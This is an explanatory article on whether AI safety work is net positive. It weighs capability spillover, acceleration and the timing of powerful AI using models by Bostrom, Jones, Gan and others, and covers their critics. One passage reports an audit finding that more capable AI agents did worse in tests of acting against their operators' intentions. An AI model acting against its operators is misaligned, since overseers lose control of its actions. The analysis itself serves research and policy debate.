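# Net-positive-impact arguments: weighing the benefits of powerful AI against its risks when investing in safety

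## What it means for a safety measure to be net positive

Work that aims to make artificial intelligence safer often also makes AI systems more useful, which brings more powerful systems closer. A safety measure is net positive if, counting both effects, it leaves the world better off than the alternative. People who fund or carry out this work disagree about how often that happens. Much of the disagreement is over factual questions about how dangerous powerful AI will be, how quickly research reduces the danger, and how much a given project speeds up AI development. Some of it is about which effects to count, since earlier AI might also mean earlier cures for disease.

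Suppose a charitable foundation receives a grant application for work to make AI models more reliable, so that they invent fewer facts and stray less often from their instructions. If the work succeeds, the models will probably be less dangerous. They will also be easier to sell, which will give the companies selling them more money to develop the next generation, and that generation may arrive a little sooner.

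The foundation needs to know the project's total expected effect, which counts every change the project would cause, including side effects, weighted by its probability. This effect is measured against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. If another group would have published the same technique two months later, the grant only brings the technique forward by two months. That limits both the harm from acceleration and the safety benefit, since the other group's version would also have made models more reliable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues against excusing capability work on the ground that others would soon do it, and holds that the harms are much higher than they may appear.

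A funder can tolerate a poor estimate of the size of a safety measure's net effect, though it will waste some money. It is worse to mistake a negative effect for a positive one, because the funder is then paying for something that does more harm than good.

Capability spillover is the part of a safety project's effect that makes AI systems generally more capable or more profitable. The idea comes from "capabilities externalities", a term Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They compare two models that both beat an older one on some safety test. One has improved only on that test. The other has also become more capable in general, and its effect on overall safety is unclear because a more capable system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They therefore ask researchers to report the change in general capability alongside the change in safety.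 Their example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model saw in training. It tends to improve as image classifiers become more accurate, but some methods improve it without raising accuracy much.

Safety and capability are hard to separate in practice. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, compares scores across panels of about twenty models. More capable models succeeded at more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but did worse in tests of whether an agent acts against its operators' intentions (−0.44). After capability was adjusted for, scores on the R-Judge benchmark correlated with good behaviour in those tests at +0.37 under one scoring rule and +0.04 under another. Applicants could therefore give a foundation only a rough estimate of spillover.

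### The accounting

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate. Let r be the risk that the project removes directly, in percentage points off the probability of catastrophe, where catastrophe means irreversible loss of human control over AI or human extinction caused by AI. Let a be the number of months by which the project brings powerful AI forward. Let m be the risk that one month of delay would remove, and b the benefit lost by one month of delay, in the same units as the risk. The net effect N is then

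N = r − a(m − b)

The term in brackets is how much the expected outcome improves if powerful AI arrives one month later, counting both the risk avoided and the benefits postponed.

Suppose the reliability project would cut the risk by 0.2 points, say from 10 percent to 9.8, and would bring powerful AI forward by a week, or 0.23 of a month. Suppose also that a month of delay would cut the risk by half a point, because safety researchers would use the extra time, and that the foundation gives no weight to getting AI's benefits earlier. The acceleration then adds 0.23 × 0.5, or 0.115 points of risk, so N is 0.085. The project is net positive, though the acceleration cancels more than half of its direct benefit. It would break even at 0.4 months of acceleration, about 12 days.

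The table keeps r at 0.2 and a at one week, and changes only the value of a month.

| m | b | N | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.085 | 12 days |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 20 days |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | none, since acceleration helps |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.03 | 6 days |

All four evaluators agree about what the project does for safety, but one would still refuse to fund it and another would count its commercial appeal in its favour. Disagreement about the value of a can also lead evaluators to different verdicts. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the discussion under it, one contributor guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Most safety projects are far smaller than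 ChatGPT, but with the first row's values, a range that wide runs from a small gain to a loss of about a quarter of a point.

One possible figure for m comes from McAleese (2022), *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) would reduce that chance by about one percentage point, or about 0.08 points a month. At that rate, the reliability project could cause more than two months of acceleration before it did net harm. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain and asks only that they be right to within a factor of ten. That is too imprecise for the foundation, because if the monthly figure were ten times higher, the break-even point would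 drop to about a week.

The b term must be converted from cures and deaths into percentage points of catastrophe risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about five million a month, or roughly 0.06 percent of everyone alive. If powerful AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, then a month of delay causes as many expected deaths as adding 0.06 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The figure is lower if the cures would take years to develop, and higher if better health and greater wealth also count.

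This conversion depends on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, so the loss from extinction includes every later generation. The same monthly deaths are very small compared with that loss. On this view, b is mainly the protection that an aligned superintelligence might provide against other threats to humanity's survival. Protection against natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is worth almost nothing over short periods. McAleese puts the risk from them at 0.0001 percentage points a year, a ten-thousandth of the risk that a year of alignment research might remove. Engineered pathogens and other new technologies could make b much larger.

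The identity is a simplification for small changes. It treats m and b as constants, although both depend on how far AI has advanced, and it assumes that nobody else changes their plans in response to the project. If a developer sees a better safety technique and decides to move faster, the calculation has to include that effect in a or reduce r.

### Hazard, and what speed does to it

Deriving m requires following risk over time. Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of getting through one month is 0.99, through two months 0.99 × 0.99, and through a year about 0.89. The sum of the monthly hazards is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − exp(−H). For the year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. This example comes from *Risk Ceilings and Development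 Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of proposals to slow frontier AI. The probability is close to H when H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. An H of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent, and twice that H gives 94 percent.

The conversion also affects what a safety project is worth. A small cut in H lowers the probability of catastrophe by exp(−H) times the cut. A cut of 0.01 lowers the probability by almost a full percentage point when the risk is near zero, but by a quarter of a point when the risk is 75 percent, because in most cases where the project prevents one disaster, another happens anyway.

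In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk that respond differently to the speed of development. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as having a powerful and poorly understood model in daily use. Step risk comes with each advance in capability, however fast developers make it, as when a lab trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

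If a lab spends six months with a model carrying a state hazard of 0.01 a month, then trains a successor at a step hazard of 0.05, the total hazard H is 0.11 and the probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent. If the lab only slows down, taking twelve months over the same advance, the state part doubles, the step part stays the same, and the probability rises to about 16 percent. But if researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards, the probability falls to about 8 percent, lower than at the original pace.

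The value of a delay is what people learn during it, minus the risk during the delay itself. Gan calculates this for a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, 18 months later if development isn't slowed. In the scenario, the probability of irreversibly losing human control during this period is 75 percent, and a month of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. A one-month pause at the start of the period lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 after subtracting the exposure during the pause, which reduces the probability of losing control by about 2.9 percentage points.

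If m is 2.9 and b is zero in the foundation's formula, a week of acceleration at that moment subtracts 0.67 points, which makes N about −0.47. The project would break even at two days of acceleration. McAleese's figure for m is about 35 times smaller. Neither figure is a measurement. Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as what that group's judgments imply.

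In Gan's scenario, the identity also quickly becomes inaccurate as changes get larger. At the initial rate, twelve months of learning would remove 1.40 of cumulative hazard, more than the total of 1.386. The exact calculation gives 0.875, since each month of learning leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. The value of a month also falls as capability rises. From about month 16, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little further development remains to be made safer. After that point m is negative, so acceleration would lower the risk, which favors it even for someone who places no value on early benefits.

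Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) generalise the argument from state risk in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They model a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and consider what happens if the world moves through the same levels faster. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does fall, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level and a better chance of long-term survival. In their example, returning the world to 1924 would lower the hazard for a while, but everyone would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

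### The order in which technologies arrive

That argument applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. A grant for more reliable AI models is not balanced in this way, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much the balance matters with a counterexample in which the hazard is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while the safety factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², on a schedule that does not depend on technology. With k below 1, cumulative hazard is finite and civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely. If k rises above 1 and the safety factor stays on the same schedule, cumulative hazard grows without limit and that chance drops to zero.

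In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the alternative to advancing all technologies at the same speed "differential technological development". It means slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He argued that bans are weak because a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere, but that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and sometimes in what order. On this view, vaccines and sensors should come before the means to engineer pathogens, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines.

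It was less obvious where AI itself belonged in the order. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would help with other risks, and its own dangers had to be faced at some point anyway. This argument treats AI as almost purely a step risk. It leaves out the possibility that another decade of alignment research would reduce that risk, which is the effect m measures.

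Funding any project that advances safety more than capability, as differential development suggests, can do net harm. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum essay, argues that some safety research is serial, meaning that each insight depends on the one before, so adding researchers cannot speed it up. In its toy example, the serial part needs 25 years and powerful AI is 26 years away. A project that brings AI forward by two years is then fatal, even if it completes all the work that researchers could have done in parallel. The numbers are invented, and how much of alignment research is serial remains a matter of judgment. But no fixed ratio of safety progress to capability progress can establish that a project is net positive, because r and a are different goods and the ratio leaves out the exchange rate between them, m − b.

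### Where the views divide

The foundation faces deep uncertainty as well as missing data. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. All three are in dispute here. Evaluators disagree about how much of the danger is state risk and whether future people count. Their probabilities also differ widely. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75 percent, while Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

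The main positions differ in how they judge the terms of the identity. Bostrom makes b so large for people now alive that, if the only alternative were never launching superintelligence, launching it at once would lengthen their expected lives at any risk of annihilation below 97 percent. A group of economists asks how much a society should spend to increase r, and finds reasons to spend far more on safety than anyone does now. Advocates of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it for good, think that m is large and that researchers would use the extra months well. Defenders of safety research that also makes AI more useful expect a large r from it, and an a of days or weeks at most. Their critics believe that, for some of this research, the harm from lost time exceeds the gain in safety. Supporters of safety-focused companies at the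 frontier apply the defenders' argument to whole firms, whose influence on the rest of the industry would have to outweigh the speed they add to the race.

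## The case for accepting high risk to get the benefits sooner

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom argues that people alive today often have reason to accept even a high risk of extinction from AI, because without AI they will die anyway. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, which anyone can safely decline to play. If the patient refuses the operation, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but success brings many more years in better health. The patient may do well to wait for a more skilled surgeon, if the disease allows it.

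Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His calculations take the person-affecting view and define catastrophe as AI killing everyone.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument allows two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without it at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

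If the launch kills everyone with probability x, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the limit on x would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let d₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and d₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

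x < 1 − (q₀ × d₁) / (q₁ × d₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case.

These limits are high partly because the alternative, never building superintelligence, is so bad. Few people in the debate want to give it up forever, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. Someone who could launch ten years later at a much lower risk should compare an immediate launch with that option instead.

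### How long to wait

Waiting to launch powerful AI gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the death rate stays constant until launch and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth each year. With an immediate launch, a person alive today has an 80 percent chance of getting the longer life. After a year the risk is down to 18 percent, but the person has a 2.5 percent chance of having died first. The overall chance is 0.975 × 0.82, or about 80 percent, so waiting a year makes almost no difference. If the risk started at 50 percent, waiting a year would raise the person's chance from 50 to about 54 percent. If it started at 5 percent, waiting would lower the chance from 95 to about 93 percent.

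Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to a threshold:

x* = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + s)

Here s is the continuous rate at which risk falls, which is 0.105 when risk falls by a tenth a year. With d₀ at 1/40 and d₁ at 1/1,400, the threshold is 18.6 percent. The table, drawn from Bostrom's results, gives the best waiting time for several starting risks.

| Annual fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
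|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research barely lowers the risk, waiting loses lives and gains little. If research is extremely fast, a year removes nearly all the danger, and there is no reason to wait longer. The longest waits make sense when progress is between these extremes, so that each year of research still helps but the work takes many years.

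These waits depend little on the figure of 1,400 years, which looks arbitrary. When risk falls by a tenth a year, even an unlimited lifespan would raise the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. The threshold changes more if the gain is modest, falling to about 6 percent with 60 years instead of 1,400.

The assumption of a constant death rate has a larger effect. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant rate, Bostrom must assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive now are decades from death. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first year of delay by a factor of more than three. With the actual death rate, and risk falling by a tenth a year, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6 percent. That threshold would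 rise slowly as today's population aged.

This matters to the foundation considering a grant for more reliable AI models. At a starting risk of 20 percent and with the model's own death rate, a month's delay removes about 0.18 percentage points of risk, while the lives lost in that month are equivalent to 0.17 points. These nearly cancel, so bringing powerful AI forward by a week hardly changes the project's value. With the actual death rate, the loss from a month's delay falls to 0.05 points. A week of acceleration then reduces the project's direct benefit of 0.2 points by about 0.03, but the project is net positive with either death rate.

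### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then assumes that some people care less about a benefit the later it comes, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 percent a year, most of the 1,400 years count for very little, and the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never drops from 97 to 44 percent.

A better quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner. It can even make discounting favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But this effect has a limit, because a larger improvement also gives people more reason to reduce the risk of losing it. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk falling by a tenth a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above 34 percent, however much better life would be afterward.

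People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin flip that would either kill them immediately or double their remaining lifespan and add a year, even though accepting would raise their life expectancy. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a utility function whose curvature, 0.26, comes from studies in health economics.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. Each column gives the starting risk and the portion of it that research removes each year.

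| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8.1 months | launch now | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

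The middle column, where safety progress is slow, is the least stable. Modest changes in values move the answer between launching immediately and waiting nearly three decades. The last column is steadier, but after the 8.4-year wait in its bottom row, the risk of killing everyone is still 20.6 percent in Bostrom's results.

### A short pause once the system exists

The argument so far assumes that each year of research removes the same fraction of the risk. But Bostrom thinks research will be most productive just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. Until they have that system, researchers must work with weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can study it directly, try to make it fail under controlled conditions, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects progress to be rapid at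 first, then slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The best pause after the system arrives is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 5 percent risk, 9.4 months if the risk would be 20 percent, 1.3 years if 50 percent, and 2.2 years if 80 percent. In the 50 percent case, the risk at the end of the pause is still about 20 percent.

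Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur across Bostrom's eight scenarios. The shorter pause lasts as long as the first burst of progress, and the longer one lasts as long as the first two stages combined. So the finding that pauses should be short depends heavily on the assumption that research slows sharply after about 16 months. If researchers were still removing a quarter of the risk each year at that point, many of the pauses would be longer.

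Bostrom also considers the case where people can choose when the system arrives. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan in the same scenario is to skip the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. With a starting risk of 80 percent, it is best not to speed up. He doubts that anyone can change the arrival date by much, because it depends mainly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. The length of the pause may be more open to choice.

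A pause of fixed length also makes no use of what developers learn during it. In Bostrom's last model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is, so they begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Each time research lowers the risk by a fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so developers can hardly distinguish the two from test results. A system with a 90 percent risk is easier to identify because it will usually fail several times in a row. After each result, the developers update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

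Testing can lengthen the pause or shorten it. In one scenario it doubles the average pause, from 1.5 to 3.0 years, and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers no longer hold back systems that keep passing the tests. In both scenarios people are better off on average by the model's measure. Bostrom adds that tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

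### When the benefit is wealth

The main benefit in these models is a longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for higher incomes, and the acceptable risk is usually much lower than in these models. In his simplest model, published in a journal in 2024, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to run it, then switches it off and keeps the standard of living it has reached.

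Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent, at a 1 percent chance of losing everything. This is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the current ratio in the United States at about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars, so the ratio rises until it reaches ten and running the AI for another year is no longer worth the risk.

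How quickly the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines. For the ratio to reach ten, consumption has to grow 55-fold when γ is 1 (log utility), but only by 57 percent when γ is 2.

| γ | Years running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
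| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio at which society should stop using the AI falls from ten to five. The ratio is already six, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values of γ is right. With log utility, doubling the annual risk cuts the time society should run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

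For γ of 2 or more, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because years of life gained are in the same units as years lost to extinction, and their value does not decline the way the value of extra consumption does. The 97 percent limit assumes the 1,400 years, so it does not apply for people who think superintelligence would make them rich but not much longer-lived. In this model, society can choose only how long to run the AI. Jones has since studied how much society should spend on making AI safer.

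### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, delay matters very little. Bostrom himself made this argument in 2003. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny part of what humanity could eventually do, while extinction loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years.

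Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else could destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder of the tradeoff between this background hazard (a state risk) and the danger of the launch (a step risk). In the model, humanity's chance of a good future is its chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of survival by the background hazard, while each year of safety research raises the chance of a good launch by some proportion. The best time to launch is when those two rates are equal.

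In the earlier case, the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, Binder's condition implies waiting about 29 years, until the risk of the launch is just under 1 percent. Bostrom's person-affecting model, with the same starting risk and safety progress, implies waiting eight months. The two calculations are nearly identical except for the hazard of waiting. Binder's uses the chance that some other disaster ends humanity, while Bostrom's uses an individual's chance of dying, which it sets 25 times higher.

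Giving future generations even a little weight greatly changes the person-affecting answer. One reader of the paper proposed testing this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the same 20 percent case, that would allow a delay of almost eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

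### Objections and replies

Critics of Bostrom's paper say that many people care about what happens after they are gone. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper considers almost nothing except the wellbeing of people now alive. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but thinks it roughly cancels out because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Everyone in that calculation is already alive, whereas Häggström also cares about future generations. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

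In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as his overall position. He said it could be one part of a more complex ethics, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He added that governments act much more as if they served current citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that people can give future generations less weight without being indifferent to human extinction. The eleven-year result supports the critic's point, since a modest sacrifice is enough to produce it.

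Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier. The best date would be later if about 70 years made a full life and further years added little. Bostrom rejects that idea, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would have given up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

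Other readers asked why everyone should be expected to get the treatments, when a small group might keep them for itself. One based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The critic added that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

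He replied that the now-or-never model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 percent. He said it leaves out fairness and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This reply answers the charge that he endorses the bargain, but it also concedes that an average of life-years cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, which applies to the later models as well.

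The models also count death as the worst result of a failed launch. Some critics fear that superintelligence could leave large numbers of people alive in permanent servitude, either to the AI or to whoever controls it. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than the formulas imply, because some failures are worse than the deaths people already face.

People may be able to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom tests a case in which mortality falls to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy as soon as the system exists, but before anyone launches it. If the system is five years away and the starting risk is 80 percent, the best pause before launch grows from 2.2 years to 7.4. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 percent lengthens the pause to 22 years. Critics objected that he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although how much people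 lose by waiting depends on it. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said that progress had been slow so far.

Häggström objects most strongly to how people will use the paper. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which lets its author make a case for speed and then disown the recommendation. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that the paper does not mention consent. A gain in average life expectancy cannot replace that consent, since the people taking the risk might reasonably refuse to take it.

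Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He points out that nobody controls the launch date and that attempts to delay it could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary pause might become permanent. These dangers apply more to proposals to slow the whole industry than to a developer that uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, because that developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up.

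Even so, he advises moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on a view that counts the deaths of people now alive as the main harm of delay. On the impersonal view, those deaths are a very weak reason to hurry. If research on the finished system is as productive as he expects, both views favour being ready to pause before launch to leave time for it.

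## The case for spending much more on reducing risk

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* asked how much danger people should accept for the benefits of AI. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) assumes that someone will build AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He concludes that we should spend a large share of national income, even if only people alive today count. This is compatible with Bostrom's case for speed, since a patient can want an operation soon and still pay a great deal for a better surgeon.

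### What a small risk of death is worth

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. The figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, such as by buying smoke alarms, and from the extra wages employers offer for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

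At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). But because the payment protects decades of remaining life, people can spread it over 20 years, at $5,000 a year or roughly 5 percent of GDP. This assumes the whole risk is removed, and a programme that removed half of it would be worth half as much. The calculation also relies on evidence that usually comes from what people would pay to avoid risks about a hundred times smaller. Someone who has already given up a large part of their income will be less willing to give up the next thousand dollars.

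Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP as people reduced economic activity to avoid infection. If that loss was reasonable, an AI risk three times as large should justify spending at least as much. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper of his, with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, found that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

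In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid. Covid clearly killed people and the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. On the other hand, Lashkari notes that some AI catastrophes, such as an extreme concentration of power, might not kill anyone, so a calculation that values only lives would leave them out.

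### The choice between consumption and safety

In Jones's formal model, society divides its income between consumption and safety for T years, after which a single catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If society spends a share g of GDP on safety each year, the risk of extinction is

R = R₀ × [1 − f + f × (1 − k)^(gT)]

Here R₀ is the risk without any spending, f is the fraction of it that money could remove, and k is the fraction of this removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline sets R₀ at 1 percent, f and k at one half, and T at ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

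Society should keep increasing its spending on safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. The benefit of safety spending is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of remaining life, which Jones puts at 180 years of average consumption for a 40-year-old American. As spending rises, the remaining risk becomes harder to reduce, and each further dollar of lost consumption matters more to people.

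The table gives some of Jones's results, changing one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
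| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future generations count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. The best share is lower at 80 percent effectiveness than at 50 percent, because less money is enough to remove most of the removable risk. The last row assumes that there will be only as many future people as there are people today, and that each of their lives is worth twice the remaining life of an average living American.

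Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, average optimal spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

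### Counting the full cost

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person but lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The formula in Jones's March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption. With a ten-year period, correcting this has the same effect on the best share as dividing the initial risk by ten. The best share is then 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent, and zero for a risk of 1 percent. Every row of the table falls to zero except the last, which falls to about 4.9 percent. Most of the 10 million runs with risks of up to 2 percent would also give zero.

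The case remains strong for anyone who thinks the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent the best amount to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that such answers are sensitive to framing and overconfidence, and quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflected its organisers' worries about extinction. That dispute matters much more in the corrected model, because a 1 percent risk no longer justifies the spending by itself.

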